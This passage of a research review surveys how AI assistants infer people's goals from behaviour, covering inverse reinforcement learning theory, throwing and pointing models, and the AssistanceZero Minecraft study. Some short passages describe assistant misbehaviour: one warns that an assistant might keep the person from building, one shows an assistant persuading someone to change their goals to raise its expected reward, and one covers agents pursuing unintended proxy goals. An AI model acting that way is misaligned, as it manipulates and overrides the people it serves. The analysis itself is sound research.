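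The designers trained a separate network for each player and for each of 30 simulated agents. Each player had completed at least 150 rounds. The designers wanted to see whether a network would rank the four people in the same order as the ratings did. Mao and colleagues report that ToMnet+ predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80 per cent accuracy, but they don't give separate figures for players and simulated agents.

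A correct ranking would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the game displayed the points for each friend. Suppose a sister is worth 20 points and is 12 steps away, while a colleague is worth 15 points and is 3 steps away. A player who wants a high score goes to the colleague, which earns 12 points instead of 8. If the experimenters had swapped the two ratings, the player would probably have followed the new numbers. The network would then have correctly inferred the game's scoring, which may not match how the player feels about either person. To test transfer, the researchers would have to check the ranking against choices outside the game, such as whom the player calls for help.

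### Inferring costs from throws

Straub and colleagues chose much simpler behaviour, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. This let them model a person's perception, expectations, costs and errors together. In their model, the thrower gets an imprecise impression m of the distance and combines it with the distance μ that they expect targets to have:

estimated distance = μ^w × m^(1−w)

with w = σ² / (σ² + σ0²)

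Here σ measures how imprecise the thrower's perception is and σ0 how uncertain their expectation is. Someone with poor eyesight has a large σ and relies more on expectation. The thrower then aims for the distance with the lowest expected cost, allowing for errors in both perception and throwing. One of the cost functions is

cost = β × (target distance − distance thrown)² + (1 − β) × (distance thrown)²

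In this formula, β sets how much accuracy matters to the thrower compared with effort, and at β = 1 effort doesn't matter at all. This β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model.

For many cost functions, no formula gives the best aim, and finding it numerically for every set of parameters would be very slow. A small neural network, trained in ten minutes, therefore computes the intended throw from m and the thrower's parameters. At each training step, the program draws random parameters, the network outputs a throw, and the thrower's expected cost serves as the loss, so nobody has to compute the best throws in advance.

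A sampling algorithm infers a person's parameters by proposing values for them. For each proposal, the network outputs the intended throws, and the model's error distribution gives the probability of the person's actual throws given the intended ones. Unlike ToMnet, this network is never given the behaviour of the person it helps to explain, so a researcher can change the prior over parameters without retraining the network, as long as the values stay within the range used in training.

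Straub and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments, with seven different cost functions, and presented the results for one participant from each:

- *Bean bags.* The targets were 0.9 to 3.4 metres away. The participant threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. The model explained this by an expected distance close to the true average of the targets, and a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the others.
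- *A sliding puck.* The participant held a button down to send a simulated puck 1 to 5 metres. The inferred expectation was very uncertain, and the data could not distinguish between the cost functions.
- *Forces.* The participant tried to produce forces of 10 to 160 newtons and was quite accurate. A cost function that includes effort fitted best, but the inferred expectation varied greatly from one cost function to another.

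The method describes people's actions well in some tasks, but the researchers did not independently measure anyone's costs or expectations. They compared the cost functions by how well each predicted responses in the same task, so the human data show that the method can predict responses within a task, but not that it transfers to other tasks.

### Two throwers with the same throws

The formula for the best throw shows why expectations and costs can be hard to tell apart. With the cost function above, it is

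intended throw = β × μ^w × m^(1−w) × constant

The constant depends only on how variable the person's perception, expectations and throws are. If w stays the same, a lower β can exactly compensate for a higher μ. Suppose Ann expects targets at 2 metres and doesn't mind effort (β = 1), while Ben expects them at 3.125 metres and does mind it (β = 0.8). Both have σ = σ0, so w is 0.5. For a target that appears to be 4 metres away, leaving out the constant, they aim for these distances in metres:

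| Conditions | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Target hard to see (w = 0.5) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Target easy to see (w = 0.2) | 3.48 | 3.05 |

When the target is hard to see, Ann and Ben throw alike at every distance, so no number of throws will distinguish them. But an assistant should tell Ann how far away the target is and offer Ben a lighter bag. Ann and Ben are real-life versions of the short-sighted agents and the agents that dislike walking, which also behaved identically.

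Making the target easier to see separates Ann from Ben, because it changes how much expectations matter but not the cost of effort. Straub and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. They estimated both the expectation and the cost of effort well from 45 throws at each of two visibility levels, but with less certainty from 90 throws at one level. They have not yet shown that this method works with people. They also found that the data mainly determine the ratio of σ0 to σ, so a researcher who wants the separate values has to measure the person's perception in another experiment.

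The method also assumes that people do the best they can given their expectations and costs. It has no parameter for a constant error, so someone who always falls short because of poor technique would appear to expect nearer targets or to dislike effort.

### Typing, pointing and choosing from menus

In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) train a network to infer a user's cognitive and physiological characteristics from their behaviour. They use existing simulators of how people type on a touchscreen, search a menu or point with a cursor, given parameters for these characteristics. Fitting the parameters to one user can take hours or days. The network, trained on simulated users, infers them in tens of milliseconds and outputs a probability distribution instead of a single estimate.

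The network first condenses a user's trials into a fixed-size summary, like ToMnet's character embedding, that doesn't depend on the order of the trials. *Supplementary Material for “Amortized Inference with User Simulations”* explains that the network weights the trials with an attention mechanism instead of summing them because this worked better in practice.

Moon and colleagues evaluated the method on real-world data from all three activities. They could measure speed and predictive performance, but it is harder to establish whether the parameters are correct for a real user. The parameters also describe how a person pursues a goal that the researchers already know. An assistant could use them to enlarge the keys for someone who often misses keys, but not to infer what that person wants to write.

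### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to train a network on simulated agents and then fine-tune it on recordings of people. This should improve its predictions, but the rescue studies don't show by how much, because neither compares the same network before and after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues' recordings contain about 300 decision points each, or more than 5,000 in total, but they come from only eight people, so a network fine-tuned on them could learn those people's peculiarities. More recordings also wouldn't help to distinguish Ann from Ben while the target is hard to see.

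Researchers can also fit the simulator to people, as Jain and colleagues did with their pilot study. They did not train a second network on purely efficient rescuers, so the benefit of the added human tendencies is unknown. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) fit simulators to people who talk to AI assistants. A language model reads a conversation and writes a description of the user, and a simulator then acts as that user in a new version of the conversation. The researchers measure fidelity by how similar the behaviour is in the two versions, so a faithful simulation need not explain the behaviour correctly. In tests on 700 conversations from seven data sets, descriptions by a small model trained for this purpose led to more faithful simulations than those by GPT-5.5, a much more general model.

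A wider training population reduces the risk that a person falls outside it. In *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation*, Moon, Liao and colleagues train a network to infer which object a user is reaching for, and vary the limb sizes and postures of their simulated users. Body size suits this approach because its range is well known, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways people form expectations or weigh costs. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the gap between simulated worlds and the real one as a question for all inference machines trained on simulated data, and says that even a very large number of simulations would probably miss knowledge specific to the case.

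None of these remedies can be trusted until it has been tested on people whose data were not used to build the simulator or train the network. The number of people in the test matters more than the number of actions. If a network works well for all eight people in a random sample, it could still fail for up to 31 per cent of the population, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With no failures among 50 people, this upper limit falls to 6 per cent, and with none among about 300, it falls to 1 per cent.

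Better-chosen tasks could help with transfer. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) train a system on simulated users to choose the experiments that reveal the most about a user's parameters. Its choices are only as good as the simulated users, but it could find contrasts like the one between clearly and poorly visible targets without a researcher having to think of them.

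To test transfer, a researcher could then use throws at both levels of visibility to infer what each thrower expects and how much each minds effort, give them a heavier bag, and predict their next throws. If the inferences are right, Ben's throws will get shorter because he minds the extra effort, while Ann will aim as far as before.

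## When an inferred reward can be acted on

If Ann's and Ben's next throws match the predictions, the costs and expectations inferred for them are good enough to predict their throws in a slightly different task. An assistant would rely more heavily on these inferences, because it searches for the action with the highest inferred reward, and that action may lead to an outcome the person has never produced.

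### What an assistant needs from a reward estimate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate an expert can accept a reward function that doesn't match the expert's intentions, as long as it improves the imitation. Someone who wants to find out what a person prefers needs the reward function to be right. For an assistant, this means that the estimate has to meet four requirements:

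- *Ranking new outcomes.* From a record of lunches at the Mexican truck, the assistant may have to choose between Korean and Lebanese food on a day when the Mexican truck is missing.
- *Surviving optimisation.* A planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which is often one with a large error. If 1,000 options are all worth 5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option will have an estimate of about 8.2.
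- *Holding in new environments.* The estimate has to stay right when the layout or the effects of actions change, as they do once an assistant starts to help.
- *Honest uncertainty.* The probabilities have to be good enough for choosing between acting, waiting and asking.

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether an estimate meets these requirements. If we multiply all the student's rewards by ten, including the penalty for walking, the numbers change a lot but every plan keeps its rank. If we instead divide the rewards by 1,000, the ranking also stays the same, but reversing the signs of these small rewards then reverses the ranking while barely changing the numbers. Skalse and Abate therefore want a distance that is small only if optimising one function in place of the other would be safe. The one they use is zero exactly when two reward functions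 rank all policies in the same order.

### One choice, three rewards

Suppose an agent takes a red object one step away instead of a blue one six steps away. It may like red, it may dislike walking, or it may be unable to see the blue object. The table gives a possible reward function for each case, followed by the value of three kinds of help. The assistant loses 2 units if it fetches the blue object and nothing if it gives the other kinds of help. The agent keeps the first object it gets.

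| | Likes red | Dislikes walking | Cannot see blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for red | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward for blue | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward per step | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Value of handing over red | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Value of fetching blue | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Value of pointing out blue | 9.9 | 5 | 9.4 |

The three agents behave identically, but each needs a different kind of help. If they are equally likely, pointing out the blue object has the highest expected value, at 8.1, versus 7.3 for handing over the red one and 5.3 for fetching the blue one. But the probability of each agent would have to come from the make-up of the training population.

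### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the most favourable case for an observer, who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

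Without further assumptions, an assistant cannot rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, and the person's reward is either 1 for the left and −1 for the right, or the reverse. If it always presses left, it may do 2 units worse than the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it does 1 unit worse on average, whichever reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, which states that whatever an assistant does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

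Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
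- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct explanation is enough to compute the policy, because one can run its planner on its reward function. No correct explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program, so its length is close to the minimum.

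This part of the argument holds in any ordinary programming language, though someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer has weaker support, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to specify the strength of each human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who pursues its negative but always does the opposite of what would achieve it, since the second explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

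People nevertheless infer each other's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. For example, we can rule out the first absurd explanation by assuming people want something, the second by assuming they sometimes make mistakes, and the third by assuming they usually take what they like when it is within reach. An observer can therefore infer a reward only if its designer supplies such assumptions.

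### How wrong the assumption can be

Most methods for inferring rewards assume one of a few standard behaviour models, none of which describes people exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. They distinguish between identifying the best policies and ranking all policies correctly.

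| Model the observer assumes | Best policies are right if the target | All policies are ranked correctly if the target |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | takes exactly the optimal actions, and all of them | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | takes the best actions most often in every state, and every action sometimes | follows the Boltzmann model with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | follows the same model with any weight on randomness |

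The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of the three, but it does not cover a person who takes the same wrong turn every day, because that person's most frequent action is not the best one.

A wrong β is harmless here, although it led to overconfidence at the fork, where the observer had seen only one or two steps. With unlimited data, the observer would learn that the target goes left four times as often as right. Left is then worth 1 unit more than right if β is 1.39, and 0.46 units more if β is 3. All the inferred differences shrink by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The scale still matters to an assistant that loses some of its own reward by helping. If it would lose 0.5 units, the first estimate would justify helping and the second would not.

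Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models guarantees finding the best policies if the observer is wrong about how actions change the world or how strongly the person discounts future rewards. The discount rate is easy to get wrong because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. However, the theorem requires the best policies to be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors of either kind to produce similar policies.

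The third requirement, holding in new environments, is hard to guarantee even with a correct behaviour model. Suppose a drinks machine delivers coffee or tea with equal probability. Someone who values coffee at 10 and tea at 0 gets an average of 5 from pressing the button, and so does someone who values both at 5. If the machine is their only source of drinks, they will always behave alike. But if a repair makes the machine deliver only tea, pressing the button is worth 0 to the first person and 5 to the second. Skalse and Abate show that such ambiguities prevent any general guarantee when the effects of actions change, although a guarantee may be possible if the observer already knows that the reward function has a restricted form.

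### Small errors in the model

These results classify reward functions only as right or wrong, but in practice the size of the error matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

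Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of behaviour, there is a true model that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one and makes the recorded actions the most probable, yet the inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. Under this true model, the person strongly favours exactly the recorded actions, but only in ranges so narrow that the overall probabilities hardly change. They acknowledge that real people are unlikely to have errors that match a data set in this way.

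Their positive result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

Here c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving the error in the model halves this limit. The result holds only if c is above zero for both the true and the assumed model. Roughly, this means if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also assume that only one reward function best fits the data, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

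The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For people who misjudge the effects of their actions, Hong and colleagues derive

KL ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × largest error in the transition probabilities

With five actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the right-hand side is 10 nats. An observer that assumed all five actions were equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.61 nats.

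The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. People often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true behaviour model. They gave the observer a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation network's share of the mixture rose.

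This shows that a better model can lead to a better estimate without sudden failures. But the mixture moved directly towards a model that was correct by construction, and the reward had only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate criticise the use of squared distance between rewards and the assumptions behind the limit. In their own analysis, very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their criticism of squared distance is weaker for Lunar Lander, where the distance measures how far the inferred pad is from the real one, than for a reward function with many parts.

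### Labels as a tie-breaker

Schwarzer and colleagues offer their labelled training data as a way round Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Bayes' rule shows why labels help:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ sum over planners of P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(reward, planner)

To compute this sum, the observer needs to know how probable each combination of reward and planner is. It can get these probabilities from how often each combination occurs in a labelled population. If the population contains no agents that pursue the opposite of their reward, for instance, the network learns to ignore that possibility.

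This solves the problem only within the population, because the choice of agents and labels still contains a normative assumption. For any behaviour and any reward, a programmer can build agents that have that reward and behave that way. Suppose one network is trained on agents that like whatever they take, and another on agents that cannot see distant objects. Both are then shown the same person walking to the red object. The first infers that the person prefers red to blue, and the second infers the opposite, yet each can be perfectly calibrated on its own population.

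The person's walk doesn't reveal which population they belong to, so neither an alarm for unusual behaviour nor more training data from the same sources would help, as with the mirrored robot arms. Doering and colleagues say that their network can recover beliefs and desires because the simulator supplied the labels. They are right not to argue that behaviour alone identifies these mental states.

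### Evidence about the person

A designer therefore needs evidence about the target beyond the behaviour that the network has to explain. One source is the same person's behaviour on a task with a known reward. Schwarzer and colleagues describe how earlier researchers used such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose good actions or what they wrongly believe about the effects of their actions. In one study, researchers estimated drivers' skill using the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

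In the example with two objects, an assistant could offer each agent a large prize for bringing the blue one. The agent that dislikes walking would go straight to it, while the one that cannot see it would have to search. The assistant could then use what it learned about the agent's eyesight to interpret the original choice. This works only if the agent sees and plans the same way in both tasks, but a person might look around more carefully when there is a prize.

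An assistant can also distinguish the three explanations by changing the situation and watching what the agent does. If it points out the blue object, only the agent that had not seen it will go there. If it then places both objects one step away, the agent that dislikes walking will take the blue one and the agent that likes red will still take the red one. Pointing out the blue object was also the best immediate help when all three explanations were equally probable.

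Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to these interventions, because it assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, including the altered ones. An agent that always takes what it likes least would still fit all the evidence. But the assistant now needs to assume only that people usually take the thing they prefer when they can see both options and reach them equally easily. This is much weaker than assuming that a simulator correctly describes how people see, plan and make mistakes.

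Asking a question is more direct. In the example, if asking reduces the reward by 1 unit and the answer is reliable, the expected value is 8.13, hardly more than the 8.1 from pointing out the blue object without asking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, so answers also need interpretation.

Corrections provide evidence about outcomes that the person would never have produced on their own. If an assistant moves a chair and the person moves it back, the person apparently prefers the old position enough to make the effort of moving it. A missing correction is harder to interpret. Someone who dislikes walking may put up with the chair's new position, and someone who can't see well may not have noticed that it moved.

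### An assistant in Minecraft

The best evidence that an assistant can act on inferred goals comes from Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025). They trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. They treat this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

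The building area is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position can hold one of nine materials or air. The person can see a plan of the house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 unit of reward, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games considered fewer than 20. People built the houses in an earlier study, so the houses have regular features, such as walls and roofs, that a network can learn.

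The assistant's network reads the history of the episode and has four outputs, or heads:

- The *goal head* gives, for each position, the probability of every material in the finished house.
- The *human action head* predicts what the person will do next.
- The *policy head* suggests actions for the assistant.
- The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.

The assistant uses these heads in a tree search, which simulates possible futures one action at a time. At each step it does the following:

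1. Select an assistant action that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a response by the person from the human action head.
3. Use the goal head to estimate the reward for both actions.
4. Add the actions to the history and run the network again. If the search has not reached this history before, use the value head to estimate the rest.

For example, if the goal head gives a probability of 0.7 that an empty position should contain wood, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Doing nothing has an immediate reward of 0, so placing the block is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5, unless waiting would lead to something better. The search can account for the value of waiting because it reruns the goal head after each simulated action by the person. A brick that the person places in one corner can change the predictions for the whole wall.

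The assistant trains with simulated people, and the heads learn from what happens in each episode. The goal head learns from the true plan with a log loss, and a penalty keeps it from changing its predictions too quickly to fit the latest houses. In a smaller test, removing this penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25 to 18 per cent.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to act without separately predicting the goal. Its assistant built nothing useful, probably because most of its blocks were wrong early in training and it learned not to work on the house. The best of several modified versions built 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero. That version was rewarded only for its own actions, and the researchers warn that such an assistant could learn to stop the person from building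 so that it can do the work itself.

### Simulated builders and real ones

During training, the assistant uses the simulated person as its model of human behaviour, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Some maximise the reward. Others imitate recordings of five people building houses in 18 episodes. An experienced player helped in half of those episodes. A third kind combines both approaches, using a tree search that starts from the imitated actions. The table shows one or two examples of each kind. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real people's actions when they build alone, so lower is better.

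| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99 |
| Reward only, tree search | 6.85 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75 |
| Real people | – | 80 |

The reward-only builders were far too efficient. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. When the researchers tested the assistants with the other builders, those trained with reward-only builders helped least and those trained with the combined models helped most. A more realistic behaviour model led to better help, as Hong and colleagues' results would suggest.

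With the combined model as the builder, AssistanceZero reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 per house and built 26 per cent of the house itself. An assistant trained first to predict builders' actions and then to imitate an expert helper saved only about four actions per house. However, AssistanceZero had trained with this same simulated builder, so its model of the builder's behaviour was correct in this test.

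The test with real people did not have this advantage. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. The assistants had not seen the houses in training. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

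This is strong evidence that an assistant can act usefully on an inferred goal with a behaviour model learned from very few people. The assistant chose its actions by optimising its own predictions, without the kind of failure that made some of Schwarzer and colleagues' robots useless. The houses were also new, although they came from the same collection as the training houses and stood in the same kind of grid.

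The task also removed much of the difficulty. The experimenters assigned the goals, and the designers knew that the reward depended only on which blocks were in the right place, so the network never had to infer whether someone placed stone because they liked it or because it was nearest. Mistakes did little harm, since anyone could remove a wrong block. The study measured how much work the assistant saved, which does not show that its probabilities were calibrated. An assistant that throws away papers or sends messages would need better evidence before acting on a probability just above 0.5.

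The builder's goal also stayed the same throughout an episode, so the assistant had nothing to gain from changing it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe what can happen when an assistant can influence what a person pursues. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 0.5. If the assistant persuades them to pursue something very easy, the result is worth 0.496 by their original reward, but 1 if the new wish counts as what they really want. An assistant that gives the second interpretation a probability of only 1 per cent will expect 0.99 × 0.496 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.501 from persuading them, so it will persuade them, although they will almost certainly be slightly worse off. Small errors in the probabilities matter more when an assistant can choose situations where those errors raise its expected reward.

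### Artificial agents as targets

An observer may also watch other AI systems, for example to find out whether one is pursuing something its developers did not intend. Labels seem easier to get here, since the developers know which reward they used in training. That reward is the correct label for an agent that computes its actions directly from it, as ToMnet's optimal planners did, but an agent that learned by trial and error may pursue something else that led to the same reward.

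Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always behind a green door. The agent may learn to find exits or to go to green doors, and either earns the full reward. If the developers label the agent "wants the exit", an observer trained on many such agents will learn to infer that they want exits, even though they may be seeking green doors. The observer will do well on every test that uses the same labels, but in a building where the green door leads to a cupboard, its forecasts and its inferred rewards could both be wrong.

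Rabinowitz and colleagues' blind targets are a milder case, because the preferred object used to train them did not affect their behaviour. The label correctly described a target's training but not anything the target was trying to reach.

Researchers can test an artificial agent much more thoroughly than a person. They can copy it, put the copies into thousands of altered mazes, and move the green door in each one. These tests would quickly show whether the agent heads for exits or green doors. But they would still reveal only the agent's policy, so the researchers would again need an assumption about how competently the agent pursues its goals.

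Researchers can also look inside the agent to infer its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

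This assumes that the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. A trained neural network has no such names, so researchers would first have to work out which of its internal quantities stand for the chance of winning. They could test an interpretation by changing the quantity and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, much as Doering and colleagues did when they edited their network's estimates of desires and beliefs.
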